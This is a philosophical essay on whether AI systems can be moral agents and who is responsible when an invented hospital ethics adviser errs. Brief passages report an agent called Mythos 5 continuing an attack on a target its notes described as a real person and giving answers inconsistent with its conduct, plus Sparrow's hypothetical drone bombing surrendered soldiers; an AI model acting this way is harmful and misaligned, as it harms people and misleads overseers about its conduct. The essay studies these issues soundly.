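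Semler finds a very strict requirement in the work of the philosopher Christian List, who attributes beliefs to organised groups because he thinks their behaviour can't be explained otherwise. For example, suppose three members of the hospital's ethics committee have to decide whether a patient's signed refusal is binding. They agree that it is binding only if she was competent when she signed, nobody pressured her, and the wording covers this treatment.

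| | Competent? | Free from pressure? | Covers the treatment? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

If the committee votes on each question and follows the results, it must rule that the refusal is binding, although every member thinks it isn't. Since no member holds the view that the refusal is binding, it is natural to attribute that view to the committee. If the software company used the ruling as a label, it would train the adviser on a judgement that no individual had made.

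In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares such groups to AI systems. Both can be goal-directed agents that affect society without being human, and he asks whether either could bear responsibility itself. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to his article, List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers had made it moral or someone had accepted liability for it. The reply considers the demand for moral AI too onerous. The comparison fits an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps much better than it fits the adviser, which has no goal.

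Semler thinks it is too strict to attribute mental states only when they are necessary to explain behaviour, because a complete account of a person's neurons might explain her behaviour without mentioning beliefs. People also need to talk about a program's beliefs more when they know less about how it works, so under this test a company could strengthen its product's claim to agency by keeping the design secret. Semler settles on a moderate version, in which a being has mental states if attributing them is useful for explaining what it does.

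The adviser fails even this test. Its weights and the committee's past rulings explain its verdicts, and saying that it believes withholding is permissible adds nothing to that explanation. If the hospital changed its policy, a doctor who relied on the adviser's supposed beliefs would expect its verdicts to reflect the change, but it would keep giving the old verdicts until someone retrained it.

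Semler reaches the same conclusion about chatbots, mainly because their apparent beliefs are unstable. A person playing twenty questions picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot asked several times to reveal its object named a different one each time, which suggests that it had never picked one. In other experiments, models decoded a message better when the answer was a common phrase, and sorted words into alphabetical order better than into reverse order. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a text predictor would expect these quirks, but someone who thinks of it as having beliefs would not.

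The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and the case is harder to sustain for recent agents. Someone who assumed that Mythos 5 was trying to finish its task would have predicted that it would continue its attack even when its notes described the target as a real person. Knowing that it predicts the next word would not have helped. A moderate interpretivist now has fair grounds for attributing goals to such agents, at least for the length of a task. Beliefs are harder to attribute, because Mythos 5's answers about its target didn't match its conduct, and interpretivism doesn't make clear which of the two shows what it believed.

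### Words without a world

Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something in the world, so a system trained only on text may have nothing to connect its words to. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islanders, learns the patterns in their messages and starts impersonating one of them. When the other islander is in danger and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, because it knows nothing about sticks.

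David Chalmers replies that a being without senses could still think about much of the world if it had language, because other people's words would connect it to the things they describe. Semler answers that this shows only what a being that can already think could do. A current chatbot could give sensible advice about sticks, so the octopus argument can no longer rely on chatbots failing at practical questions. Its defenders can still say that good advice doesn't prove that the words mean anything to the chatbot.

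Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's proposal gives a clearer answer about classifiers. They hold that an internal state refers to something in the world if the state carries information about that thing and the system's history sets a standard by which the state can be accurate or inaccurate. The adviser's internal states carry information about refusals, because doctors report refusals in their summaries. But its training compared its outputs only with the committee's rulings. By this standard, its verdict represents at most what the committee would rule, and an output that matched a mistaken ruling would count as accurate.

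A deontic moral agent also needs moral concepts. A common test for having concepts is whether a thinker can recombine them, so that anyone who can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" can also think "cats are cute". The adviser can attach "impermissible" to a new case, but it can't use the idea to judge whether one act is worse than another or whether a rule is unjust. Language models can do this in words, and the small ones that Liga and colleagues studied usually distinguished moral matters from matters of taste or prudence. Concepts therefore give a weaker reason than mental states do to deny that chatbots are deontic agents.

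### Hills's six abilities, tried on one case

Alison Hills holds that people understand why something is wrong if they have six abilities. Suppose a surgeon operates on a competent patient who has refused, and the case is labelled impermissible. The operation is wrong because the decision was the patient's to make and she said no.

| Ability | In this case | The adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | See the point when a colleague explains that the patient has the right to decide | No, it has no way to use an explanation |
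| Explain it in one's own words | Say why the surgeon acted wrongly | No, it has only two outputs |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Hear that she was competent and refused, and conclude that operating was wrong | It gives the right label |
| Do the same in a similar case | Conclude that it is wrong to give blood to a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses it | Perhaps, though METHAD struggled with this kind of case |
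| Supply the reason for a given conclusion | Hear that operating was wrong, and point to her refusal | No |
| Do the same in a similar case | Hear that the transfusion was wrong, and point to his refusal | No |

The adviser seems to have one of the six abilities and may have another. Even the first is doubtful, because a printed table of rulings would also give the right label for any case it contained.

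Chatbots produce suitable text for all six abilities. Semler considers this superficial, especially for the last three. She cites evidence that models failed questions that required two steps, such as naming the mother of the singer of "Superstition", and that their accuracy at multiplication fell sharply as the numbers got longer. They also gave up correct answers when users raised invalid objections. She also cites low scores on the ETHICS benchmark, but those came from 2020 models.

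The leading models of 2026 are far better at multi-step reasoning, so most of this evidence no longer applies to them. They are also good at giving moral reasons, as their lists of criteria for the MoReBench dilemmas showed. It is less certain that these abilities hold up under pressure, given Mythos 5's one-sided arguments about its target.

Semler also mentions research in which models' written reasoning left out the hints that had swayed their answers. This matters less for Hills's account than it may seem, because her list requires someone to explain why the act was wrong. People can do this well even when they are mistaken about what led them to their view.

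Paulina Sliwa rejects the list because it "conflates having moral understanding and having the ability to articulate it". On her account, moral understanding is knowing right from wrong, and people sometimes know that an act is wrong without being able to say why. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. Nomy Arpaly credits him with responding to what makes helping Jim right. Semler replies that Huck doesn't yet understand morality well enough to deserve full praise.

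Sliwa's account looks more promising for a classifier, which can't articulate anything. But a person who knows something normally believes it, and the adviser has no beliefs on either of the theories Semler considers. Sliwa allows several routes to moral knowledge, including emotional experience, but Semler doubts that she would attribute such knowledge to something that cannot reason at all. The adviser's record is also a weak basis for attributing knowledge to it. The adviser may be reliable on cases like the 3,000 in the committee's files, but nobody has shown this for a case like the ventilator.

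### Consciousness

Many people would say, more simply, that the adviser is not a moral agent because it feels nothing. Philosophers call the capacity to have experiences phenomenal consciousness. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being. They distinguish this from access consciousness, which means only that information is available for reasoning, memory and other mental processes.

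Kenneth Himma's essay *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* examines whether the conditions for holding someone accountable already presuppose consciousness. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, cites him for the claim that deliberation and understanding require it. Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that functions exactly like a person but has no experiences. As Semler presents it, Véliz's argument runs roughly as follows:

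1. To act for moral reasons, an agent must feel their pull, which involves caring about the pleasure or pain it may cause.
2. Only a being with some experience of pleasure and pain can care in this way.
3. Algorithms have no such experience.
4. Therefore algorithms do not act for moral reasons and are not moral agents.

Semler rejects the first two steps. She argues that each capacity moral agency requires could exist without feeling. A traveller who takes her passport to Zurich acts on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but that belief doesn't feel like anything. A person who has never lost anyone can have the concept of grief. People also make some moral decisions without feeling inclined to act that way, or while feeling inclined to do the opposite. A being without experiences could still care about others in the sense of wanting them to do well, and it might have fewer selfish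 desires to get in the way.

Véliz claims that an agent needs some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, though not with every kind of pain, and can work out the rest from there. Semler answers that ordinary sadness doesn't teach anyone what depression is like, and that people can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without any idea of what its suffering feels like. This weakens the claim that people reason outwards from their own feelings. The strongest reply is that Semler's examples all involve conscious people who lack one particular experience, so they don't show that someone who had never felt anything would see why suffering matters. Semler concedes that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness.

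She also asks readers to imagine a zombie that has hurt someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers compensation. She doesn't see why its lack of feeling should excuse it. Readers who already agree with Véliz will probably say that the zombie only behaves as if it understood, so the example is unlikely to change their minds.

Psychopaths are often good at working out what others feel but don't share the feeling, and some philosophers conclude from this that moral agency requires shared feeling. Semler suggests instead that psychopaths may be bad moral agents, or that failures of self-control explain their behaviour.

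Philosophers also disagree about whether humans must be conscious to be morally responsible. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, argue that consciousness is relevant to moral responsibility but not necessary for it. Neil Levy, in a book that Caruso (2015) summarises, argues that it is necessary, but he means that people must be conscious of some of the facts that give their act its moral significance, such as that the gun was loaded. Citing Levy, Semler accepts a requirement of this kind, but she takes it to concern access consciousness, which a machine could have without feeling anything.

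There is no good reason to think that a two-label classifier has experiences, and a better score on moral cases would not change that. The 2026 results for chatbots are not a good reason to think that chatbots have experiences either, because they measure what the systems write and do. Anyone who accepts Véliz's argument would need a different kind of evidence before calling any of these systems a moral agent.

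### Commitment and ownership

A person who promises to visit a friend in hospital takes on a commitment. If she doesn't go, she can recognise that she has let her friend down. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't take on commitments:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent needs states that are meaningful to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
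3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack it.
5. Therefore they are not morally responsible for anything.

Keshet explains "meaningful to the agent itself" by comparing a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. A thermometer that reads 22°C when the temperature is 15°C is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who use it.

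The title refers to how a chatbot produces text. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. Suppose a chatbot can answer only "permissible", with a score of 2, or "impermissible", with a score of 1. It answers "permissible" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. Someone who asks three times may get both answers, although the patient and the reasons are the same. Keshet argues that this variation is not a choice, because acting freely depends on being the author of one's actions, and randomness doesn't make an agent the author of what it does.

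He is right about that, but it matters little, because a developer can switch the randomness off by always taking the most likely token, and the adviser never had any. The argument depends on premise 4. Keshet defends it by saying that the models are trained to predict the next token, that sampling plays no part in training, and that statistical correlations rather than reasons determine the output. The claim about sampling isn't true of most current chatbots, which are trained partly by reinforcement learning on answers they sampled themselves.

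Describing a mechanism also can't show by itself that nothing else is going on. Semler takes this point from Millière and Cameron Buckner, who note that a piano produces harmony even though it is a set of hammers hitting strings. People have commitments even though their brains are made of cells that fire. So Keshet needs to explain why a statistical mechanism in particular rules out commitment.

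His better evidence is that a model may say in one conversation that people should keep their promises, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. The experiments in which models' verdicts shifted with wording and user pressure partly support him. But Claude Opus 5.5's objections to attacking outsiders are closer to what one would expect of an agent with a commitment.

Consistency would not be enough for Keshet, though. Functionalists define mental states by what they do, and he replies that even the right functional organisation isn't enough unless the system's states mean something to it. He doesn't describe an observation that would show that they do, so it is hard to see how any test result could count for or against his view.

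A more practical difficulty is identifying who would hold the commitment. Thousands of people can use the same model at once in separate conversations. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein have suggested that each conversation might produce a different agent with its own beliefs. If so, an agent that made a promise might no longer exist by the time anyone could hold it to that promise. The adviser avoids this difficulty because it never commits to doing anything and, like the thermometer, gives a reading that other people use.

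### The standards compared

The table applies each standard to the hospital's adviser.

| Standard | What it demands | Does the adviser meet it? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour at a level of description (*On the Morality of Artificial Agents*) | Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability | Not over one evening; yes over a year, if the description includes automatic retraining | A different choice of what to observe |
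| Fitness for use (Brophy) | Ten functional criteria, which do not imply agency | No, because it gives no reasons and can't suggest alternatives | Sound explanations and good conduct in unfamiliar cases |
| Mental states, interpretivist | Behaviour that beliefs and desires help to explain | No | Stable goals pursued through changing circumstances, as some 2026 agents show within a task |
| Mental states, representationalist | Internal states that represent the world | At most, it represents what the committee would rule | Training that checks its states against the facts, and evidence that it reasons with them |
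| Responsiveness to moral reasons (Semler) | Noticing moral reasons, recognising them as moral and acting on them | At most, it notices some of them | Verdicts that follow the reasons when people's approval points the other way, and conduct that follows the verdicts |
| Moral understanding, Hills | Six abilities to follow, give and use explanations | One, perhaps two | Explanations that stay sound in new cases and under pressure |
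| Moral understanding, Sliwa | Knowing right from wrong, with or without an explanation | No, if knowledge requires belief | Beliefs, and reliable verdicts on unfamiliar cases |
| Consciousness, Himma and Véliz | Experience, including some pleasure and pain on Véliz's view | There is no reason to think so | Evidence of experience, or acceptance of Semler's argument that it is unnecessary |
| Commitment (Keshet) | States that mean something to the system, and actions it regards as its own | No | Unclear, since Keshet does not accept functional evidence as sufficient |

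## Who is morally responsible for what the system does

Suppose the doctor in the invented hospital reads the adviser's answer, "permissible", and withholds the ventilator, and the patient dies. The next day a technician checks the implant's recordings and finds that the "yes" was accurate and the patient had changed her mind. Her daughters want to know who is responsible. The adviser is a poor candidate because it meets almost none of the standards for moral agency.

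### Control and knowledge

Moral responsibility usually requires control over an act and knowledge of what it involves, or at least the chance to find out. Semler also requires moral knowledge, so a man who reads a notebook he finds on a table may be to blame only if he knew that it was somebody's diary and that reading other people's diaries is wrong. Ignorance is a weak excuse when the facts are easy to get. For example, a doctor may not know that an implant makes mistakes because she never read the card attached to it, but she could have known.

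Matthias (2004) explains in *The responsibility gap* that the maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user along with the instructions. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Few people would blame a NASA technician for steering a vehicle into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

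The hospital case involves four parties.

| Party | What it could have done | What it could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members (labellers) | Ruled carefully and recorded their reasons | Very little, if nobody told them that their rulings would train a program |
| Software company (developer) | Added a third label, such as "ask the committee"; made the program flag unfamiliar cases | That doctors would type in cases unlike the 3,000 |
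| Hospital (deployer) | Limited the adviser to familiar kinds of case; kept a committee member on call at night | That its own wards would produce such cases, and that tired doctors might simply follow the screen |
| Doctor (user) | Asked the patient again; phoned a colleague | That the implant might be right, and that the adviser might not have taken it into account |

The committee members are responsible for their rulings. If they once let a family overrule a competent patient, they wronged that patient. But it would be unfair to blame them for the ventilator decision, because they had no control over how a company later used their rulings. That changes once they know that a program will apply their votes to strangers, which gives them a reason to ask for a label that means "we couldn't decide".

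The doctor had the most direct control. Suppose that, given the signed statement, the patient was four times as likely to refuse a ventilator as to accept one. Because the implant gets one answer in five wrong, a single "yes" would only make the odds even. Asking twice more might have taken a minute, and three "yes" answers in a row would have raised the probability that she wanted the ventilator to 94%, if the implant's errors are independent of each other.

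Whether she is to blame for not asking depends on what the hospital had told her and how much time she had. If it had told her that the adviser's answers represented the committee's views and left her alone with 30 patients, it had taken away much of her control. Blaming only her would make her what some researchers call a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a machine she could barely influence.

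### Labels as a form of control

Matthias describes how programmers gradually lose control. A programmer who writes a program line by line can inspect every instruction, and every error is her own. If she instead trains a neural network by example, she can't directly inspect what it has learned and has to infer it from tests. If the network also keeps learning while people use it, the earlier test results go out of date.

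He also notes that the designer of a neural network still decides what goes in, what comes out and what the outputs mean. For the hospital's adviser, the software company chose one committee's files and reduced the pages of argument in each case to one of two words. Each choice influenced the verdict on the ventilator without determining it, and the company could have chosen differently. The team behind METHAD, the clinical program that tended to override refusals, reduced this tendency by adding cases in which the patient's autonomy was decisive. A developer who can do that has some control over the verdicts, even though nobody wrote a rule.

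The choice of labels also affects what kind of mistakes the system makes. The adviser had only two labels, so it had to answer a question it had no good basis for answering. If it had been given a third, it might have told the doctor to call the committee.

The hospital can foresee the risk that its doctors will use the system on cases unlike its training data. Suppose they consult it 20 times a week and one question in a hundred is unlike anything in that data. The hospital should expect about ten such questions a year, and the chance of getting none in a year is about 1 in 35,000. It can't predict that a woman with a brain implant will arrive on a particular night, but if it makes no plans for unfamiliar cases, it can't claim that they took it by surprise.

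What the company disclosed partly determines how much of this risk belongs to the hospital and how much to the company. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that if a manufacturer has told buyers that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle anyway take on the responsibility. Similarly, Matthias thinks that a maker of lifts that learn might be responsible for selling them without properly warning buyers of the dangers. If the software company warned that nobody had tested the adviser on unfamiliar cases, and the hospital still put it on every ward, the hospital accepted the risk. If the company advertised sound advice on any case, much of the responsibility stays with the company. But a warning shouldn't clear the company entirely. If it could cheaply have made the screen display "no similar case on file", it should have done that too.

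### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias believes that learning machines leave some harms for which nobody is responsible. His argument is roughly:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict what it will do.
2. Neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine can predict everything it will do.
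3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of what learning machines do.

He thinks society can't realistically give such machines up, so it will have to deal with the gap. In one of his examples, a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which costs her company a great deal of money. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and injures a child.

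Premise 1 is too strong if it requires people to foresee the particular harm. A drunk driver can't predict whom he will hit, but he is responsible because he could foresee that he might hit someone. Similarly, if a company sells a robot that can change its own gait while it is in a room with toddlers, the company can foresee collisions. If premise 1 only requires people to foresee the general kind of harm, premise 2 is often false. The responsibility gap then covers only harms whose general kind no careful person would have foreseen.

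Matthias also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no specialist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made it tell more healthy people that they are ill. He thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. It may well be unjust to blame her, but people can be answerable even for a choice that turns out to be defensible. She can still explain why she preferred false alarms to missed cancers, and a patient who has spent a month expecting to die is entitled to that explanation.

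Sparrow's argument is about machines with some capacity to set their own ends. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that correctly identifies soldiers as having surrendered and deliberately bombs them anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

1. Using a weapon in war is ethical only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
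2. If a weapon is autonomous enough to make choices that its programmers can't predict or control, they are not responsible for those choices.
3. If it really chooses its own targets, the officer who sent it out is not responsible for the deaths either.
4. The weapon itself is not responsible, because holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and it can't suffer.
5. Therefore, using such weapons is unethical.

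Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions that their commanders don't control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. The comparison also suggests a problem with premise 3. People condemn a commander for sending children into battle even if he couldn't control what they did there, and it seems fair to hold him responsible for the killings he could have expected. An officer who releases a weapon that might bomb prisoners is in a similar position.

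Sparrow says that when something with little or no autonomy contributes to a harm, any responsibility belongs to whoever put it in a position to do so. The adviser in the hospital has no ends of its own and has far less autonomy than his argument for a responsibility gap requires, so the argument doesn't create a gap there.

### Whether there is really a gap

Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020). John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarises Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If people can trace responsibility for a harm to a human, there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target of blame either, then nobody is responsible and the demand to find someone is mistaken, so there is still no gap.

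This is right about earthquakes but overlooks a difference with advisers. Semler uses Christian List's definition, under which a responsibility gap requires, among other things, that a normal human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. If a consultant had told the doctor over the phone that withholding the ventilator was permissible, without asking about the implant, the daughters could have demanded an explanation from the consultant. They lost that possibility when the hospital replaced the consultant with a program, even if no one is now a fitting target of blame.

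*Find the Gap* (2024) gives a better reason for doubting that AI creates a special responsibility gap. People routinely hold each other responsible for what they do with incomplete knowledge and control. The paper treats responsibility as a flexible set of social practices, justified partly because they make people more responsible over time. If the daughters hold the hospital to account, it will probably test its next adviser more carefully. Usefulness can't be the whole justification, though, because punishing an innocent nurse might also make the staff more careful.

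A third group accepts that a few harms will have no culprit and considers this normal. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone involved took reasonable care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that such blameless harms are also acceptable with machines if the risk is as low as technology allows and no one bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this comes close to assuming the answer. Engineers have had a long time to work out what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the dispute is about what it means for a program whose behaviour depends on its manufacturer, its programmers and its users.

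### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility, any of which may be missing, and think that Matthias and his critics argue about only one of them. The table applies these distinctions to the hospital.

| Gap | What is missing | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Small: the company and the hospital could both have prepared for unfamiliar cases |
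| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the reasons for a decision to the people it concerns | Large: the doctor can't say why the screen showed "permissible" |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decisions to citizens | Large, if the hospital is public and the company keeps the design secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Depends on the staff: an engineer may think that ethics is the committee's job |

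This is the most useful of the replies, because the gaps have different remedies. Finding someone to blame would not help the doctor explain the verdict. A program that output reasons with its verdicts might help with that, but it wouldn't make the engineer more conscientious. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also distinguish two ways of failing in active responsibility. Some people don't realise they have a duty. Others know they have one but lack the training to carry it out, or can't resist pressure from their superiors. A night doctor whose manager complains whenever she wakes a committee member is in the second group.

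They stress that these problems predate learning machines. It has long been hard to find the person responsible for a decision in a large bureaucracy, because so many people contribute a little to it. In their example of a partly automated car, the contributors include the driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and several public agencies.

Chains of programs make this worse. Suppose the hospital adds a program that writes the case summaries and connects the adviser to an agent that orders equipment. If each of the three programs gets 95% of cases right, and any error spoils the result, about one case in seven goes wrong. The summary program might leave out the implant's "yes" because it classes the answer as equipment data. The adviser then gives a sensible verdict on the summary, and the agent carries it out. The makers of the adviser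 and the agent can both show that their products worked as designed, and the maker of the summary program can say that nobody asked for a device's output to be treated as a patient's words.

The hospital joined the three programs, so it was in the best position to test them as a chain. Adding a person at the end might not help much, because a nurse who sees only "ventilator not required" has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Sparrow raises the same problem about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, but that decision depends mainly on how the computer has classified the aircraft.

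### Taking responsibility on

To avoid cases where nobody is responsible, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding her post. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, objects that a commander who took every precaution doesn't come to be at fault by announcing that she accepts blame, just as people don't become worthy of hatred by declaring that they are. If she was careless, she deserves blame whether or not she accepted it.

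Kiener argues that people can nevertheless make themselves answerable. He compares this to consent: just as a patient who says "you may operate" gives the surgeon a new permission, someone who says "I will answer for this" can take on a new duty. They can do so before or after the harm, whereas the commander in Champagne and Tonkens's proposal must promise beforehand. Kiener accepts that this fills only the gap in answerability, and that it may have a limited effect even there.

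The medical director could therefore promise the daughters that she will answer for what happened, even if she had no part in buying the adviser. That would matter to them, but it would matter much more if she could also find out why the adviser gave its verdict. She would need records of what the doctor typed in, what similar cases the files contained, and how the company had tested the program. A hospital that wants to answer for its adviser has to arrange for those records before anything goes wrong.

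### If the system were a moral agent

The adviser isn't a moral agent, but some future system might be, which would change who is responsible for what. Semler distinguishes agents that can do wrong from agents that people can also hold accountable, which leaves three possibilities.

If the system is not a moral agent, it does nothing wrong, whatever harm it causes. Semler imagines a giraffe that takes money from a bank. The giraffe can't steal, because it has no concept of stealing, but a manager who put a giraffe in charge of security did something wrong. Likewise, the moral questions in the hospital's case are all about what people did: how the company trained the adviser, why the hospital bought it, and how the doctor used it.

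Deborah Johnson argues that computer systems remain products of human decisions however independently they behave (quoted in Behdadi and Munthe, *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, 2020). Frances Grodzinsky and her colleagues similarly argue that designers stay responsible for a program even if it has changed so much that nobody can recognise their original intentions in it.

A system that can act wrongly but can't be blamed for it would create a real gap in responsibility. Semler compares it to a child put in charge of welfare payments. If the child distributes the money unfairly, nobody is accountable for that wrong, though whoever appointed the child is accountable for the appointment. Semler thinks this may often be enough, but that the gap becomes troubling when many people each contribute a little to creating an agent and then release it. AI agents that pursue goals over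 long tasks may be closer to this kind of system than the adviser is, although Semler denies that any existing system has reached that point.

The remaining possibility is that the system itself is fully responsible for its acts. List has suggested treating some AI systems like organised groups, which he thinks can bear a certain kind of moral and legal responsibility. Sparrow holds that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. If he is right, a hospital could reduce its responsibility by buying a more sophisticated adviser.

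One agent can be fully responsible for a wrong without reducing anyone else's responsibility for it. Suppose a hospital hires a surgeon who operates on a patient against her will. The surgeon is fully responsible. If the hospital ignored two earlier complaints, or paid her by the operation and gave her no time to talk to patients, it is fully responsible for its own part too. Semler also allows that someone can share responsibility for another agent's wrong because she had a duty to oversee that agent or accepted a role that included answering for it.

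An employer's share of responsibility shrinks in some cases. If the surgeon had an excellent record, the hospital supervised her properly, and she forged the consent form, it would be unfair to blame the hospital. Likewise, even if a machine were a fully responsible agent, the deployer's share would shrink only if the deployer had good evidence that it could trust the machine, kept checking it, and had no reason to expect what happened.

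There are also reasons to expect more of a deployer than of an employer. A surgeon brings her own training and conscience to the job and can refuse an order or resign, whereas a developer chose the machine's training, and the deployer may have set its goals and removed its option of refusing. Sparrow compares programmers to parents, who aren't responsible for what their grown children do. But a developer may build a machine for a particular job and lease it to a hospital, which makes the developer's role different from a parent's.

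Even a fully responsible machine might be a poor substitute for a person in some jobs. Semler asks what would change if such a machine had no feelings. She sees no obvious problem with letting it run a garage and decide whether a customer with a sick cat may jump the queue. She is much more doubtful about letting it command soldiers and decide which of them to send on a mission that may kill them. This is partly because she thinks some relationships, and some ways of taking responsibility, depend on feelings. Such a machine might give the daughters a full explanation and compensation, but it couldn't feel remorse.

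### Accurate decisions that people shouldn't delegate

So far, something has always gone wrong. Semler argues that people can do wrong by delegating a moral decision even when the machine decides correctly. An executive, Camilla, has to dismiss one of two employees. There is a right answer, but she has no time to work it out. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager or ask an AI system. Semler assumes that the assistant and the AI would both make the choice that Camilla would have made herself, and would give good reasons for it. Her argument against using the AI goes roughly like this:

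1. Only a moral agent can wrong someone. Anything else can only harm her.
2. If a program decides whom to dismiss, the decision itself can't wrong the person who loses her job.
3. People have an interest in being the kind of being that others can wrong, because it allows them to demand an apology, compensation or an admission of injustice.
4. People who hand over their moral decisions also shrink their own moral lives and lose practice in deciding.
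5. Therefore, it is wrong to hand certain moral decisions to a program, even an accurate one.

You can complain to a passer-by who pushes you over, but not to the wind. Most people would still rather have neither a broken arm nor a complaint than have both. Semler replies that if nobody ever made you a promise, nobody could break one to you, but you would lose something valuable. She thinks the same is true of rights, because no one can respect a woman's right to a fair decision if no one can violate it.

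Premise 2 is the weakest step. A program may pick the name, but Camilla or her company dismisses the employee. If Camilla had picked the name by tossing a coin, the employee could still say that Camilla had dismissed her unfairly, and no one would reply that only the coin had made the decision. Semler considers the reply that Camilla wrongs the employee, and answers that this locates the wrong in the use of an algorithm, not in the mistaken dismissal. That seems right only if the dismissal is no longer Camilla's act, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't be hers, since she signed the letter.

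The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this. A manager who lets a program make every hard decision about her staff has given up an important part of her job, even if the program chooses well. Semler sensibly allows delegation when little is at stake for those affected and the delegator's own moral life stays largely intact. She sees nothing wrong, for example, with an automated calendar that decides whose meeting comes first. The person affected can also waive her objection, but the delegator can't waive it for her.

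Danaher defends a further exception for tragic choices, in which every option leaves some moral stain. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who will die without it might reasonably be glad to have a program choose between them. Semler concedes that delegating the choice may sometimes be better in such rare cases.

By Semler's standard, the doctor should not have let the adviser decide about the ventilator, because the question was difficult and a life depended on it. She formally kept the decision, but Semler treats deferring to a machine's answer like delegating if the person isn't making the decision herself. The doctor could have used the adviser without deferring or delegating if she had treated "permissible" as one opinion and gone back to the patient.

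Semler's argument leaves out the value of accuracy. If a future adviser made far fewer mistakes than doctors, insisting on a human decision would expose more patients to the wrong treatment. Many patients would waive their objection to avoid that. Those who can't speak can't waive it unless they said beforehand what they wanted.

### Whether to build such machines at all

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents are inadequate, and challenged researchers to find better ones. They used the term for robots that reason about moral questions, including questions beyond safety, without live human input. Formosa and Ryan take up the challenge in *Making Moral Machines* (2021). They count a neural network trained on ethical data as a possible artificial moral agent if it can adjust to new situations, so the dispute covers systems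 trained on labelled cases.

One argument against such machines is that nobody knows how to put ethics into computational form. Formosa and Ryan answer that programs learned to play Go like experts, even though people can't fully write down how to do that either. This is a good reply to the claim that it can't be done, but it is less reassuring about checking the result, because we can judge a Go program by whether it wins and have no similar test for moral verdicts.

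Another is that people disagree about ethics. Formosa and Ryan point out that people agree about a great deal, such as that killing for fun is wrong, and that medicine and the laws of war have widely accepted principles. But hospitals rarely need advice on points everyone accepts. METHAD's designers left out the principle of justice because people disagreed too much about it, but a doctor who has to choose between two patients needs that principle.

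A third objection is that robots should remain useful servants, and that it would be wrong to treat a moral agent as one. Formosa and Ryan reply that a simple system can make moral judgements in a narrow field without having any moral standing, so using it as a servant doesn't wrong it. Their example is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if it can't avoid a crash, swerves towards the lane with fewer.

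They conclude that developers should keep building such machines responsibly, and that people should debate which kinds to use, where and for what purpose. This is more persuasive than a general argument for or against the machines. A program that reminds a doctor to ask whether a refusal is still valid could do a lot of good in the hospital, although it would be trained on much of the same data as one that tells her what is permissible.

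Behdadi and Munthe propose replacing the question of whether machines are moral agents with the question of how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as assigning responsibility. They consider the debate over moral agency confused, because the two sides often mean different things by the same words, and of little practical use, because neither side's definition determines how people should treat a machine.

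In the hospital, this would mean considering each practice separately. Doctors consult colleagues, sign orders, explain decisions to families, apologise, and sometimes lose their licences. They could reasonably consult a program too, since people already consult books and databases. Letting the program sign orders would be a mistake, because the signature exists so that someone can later be asked to explain the order, and the program can't explain anything.

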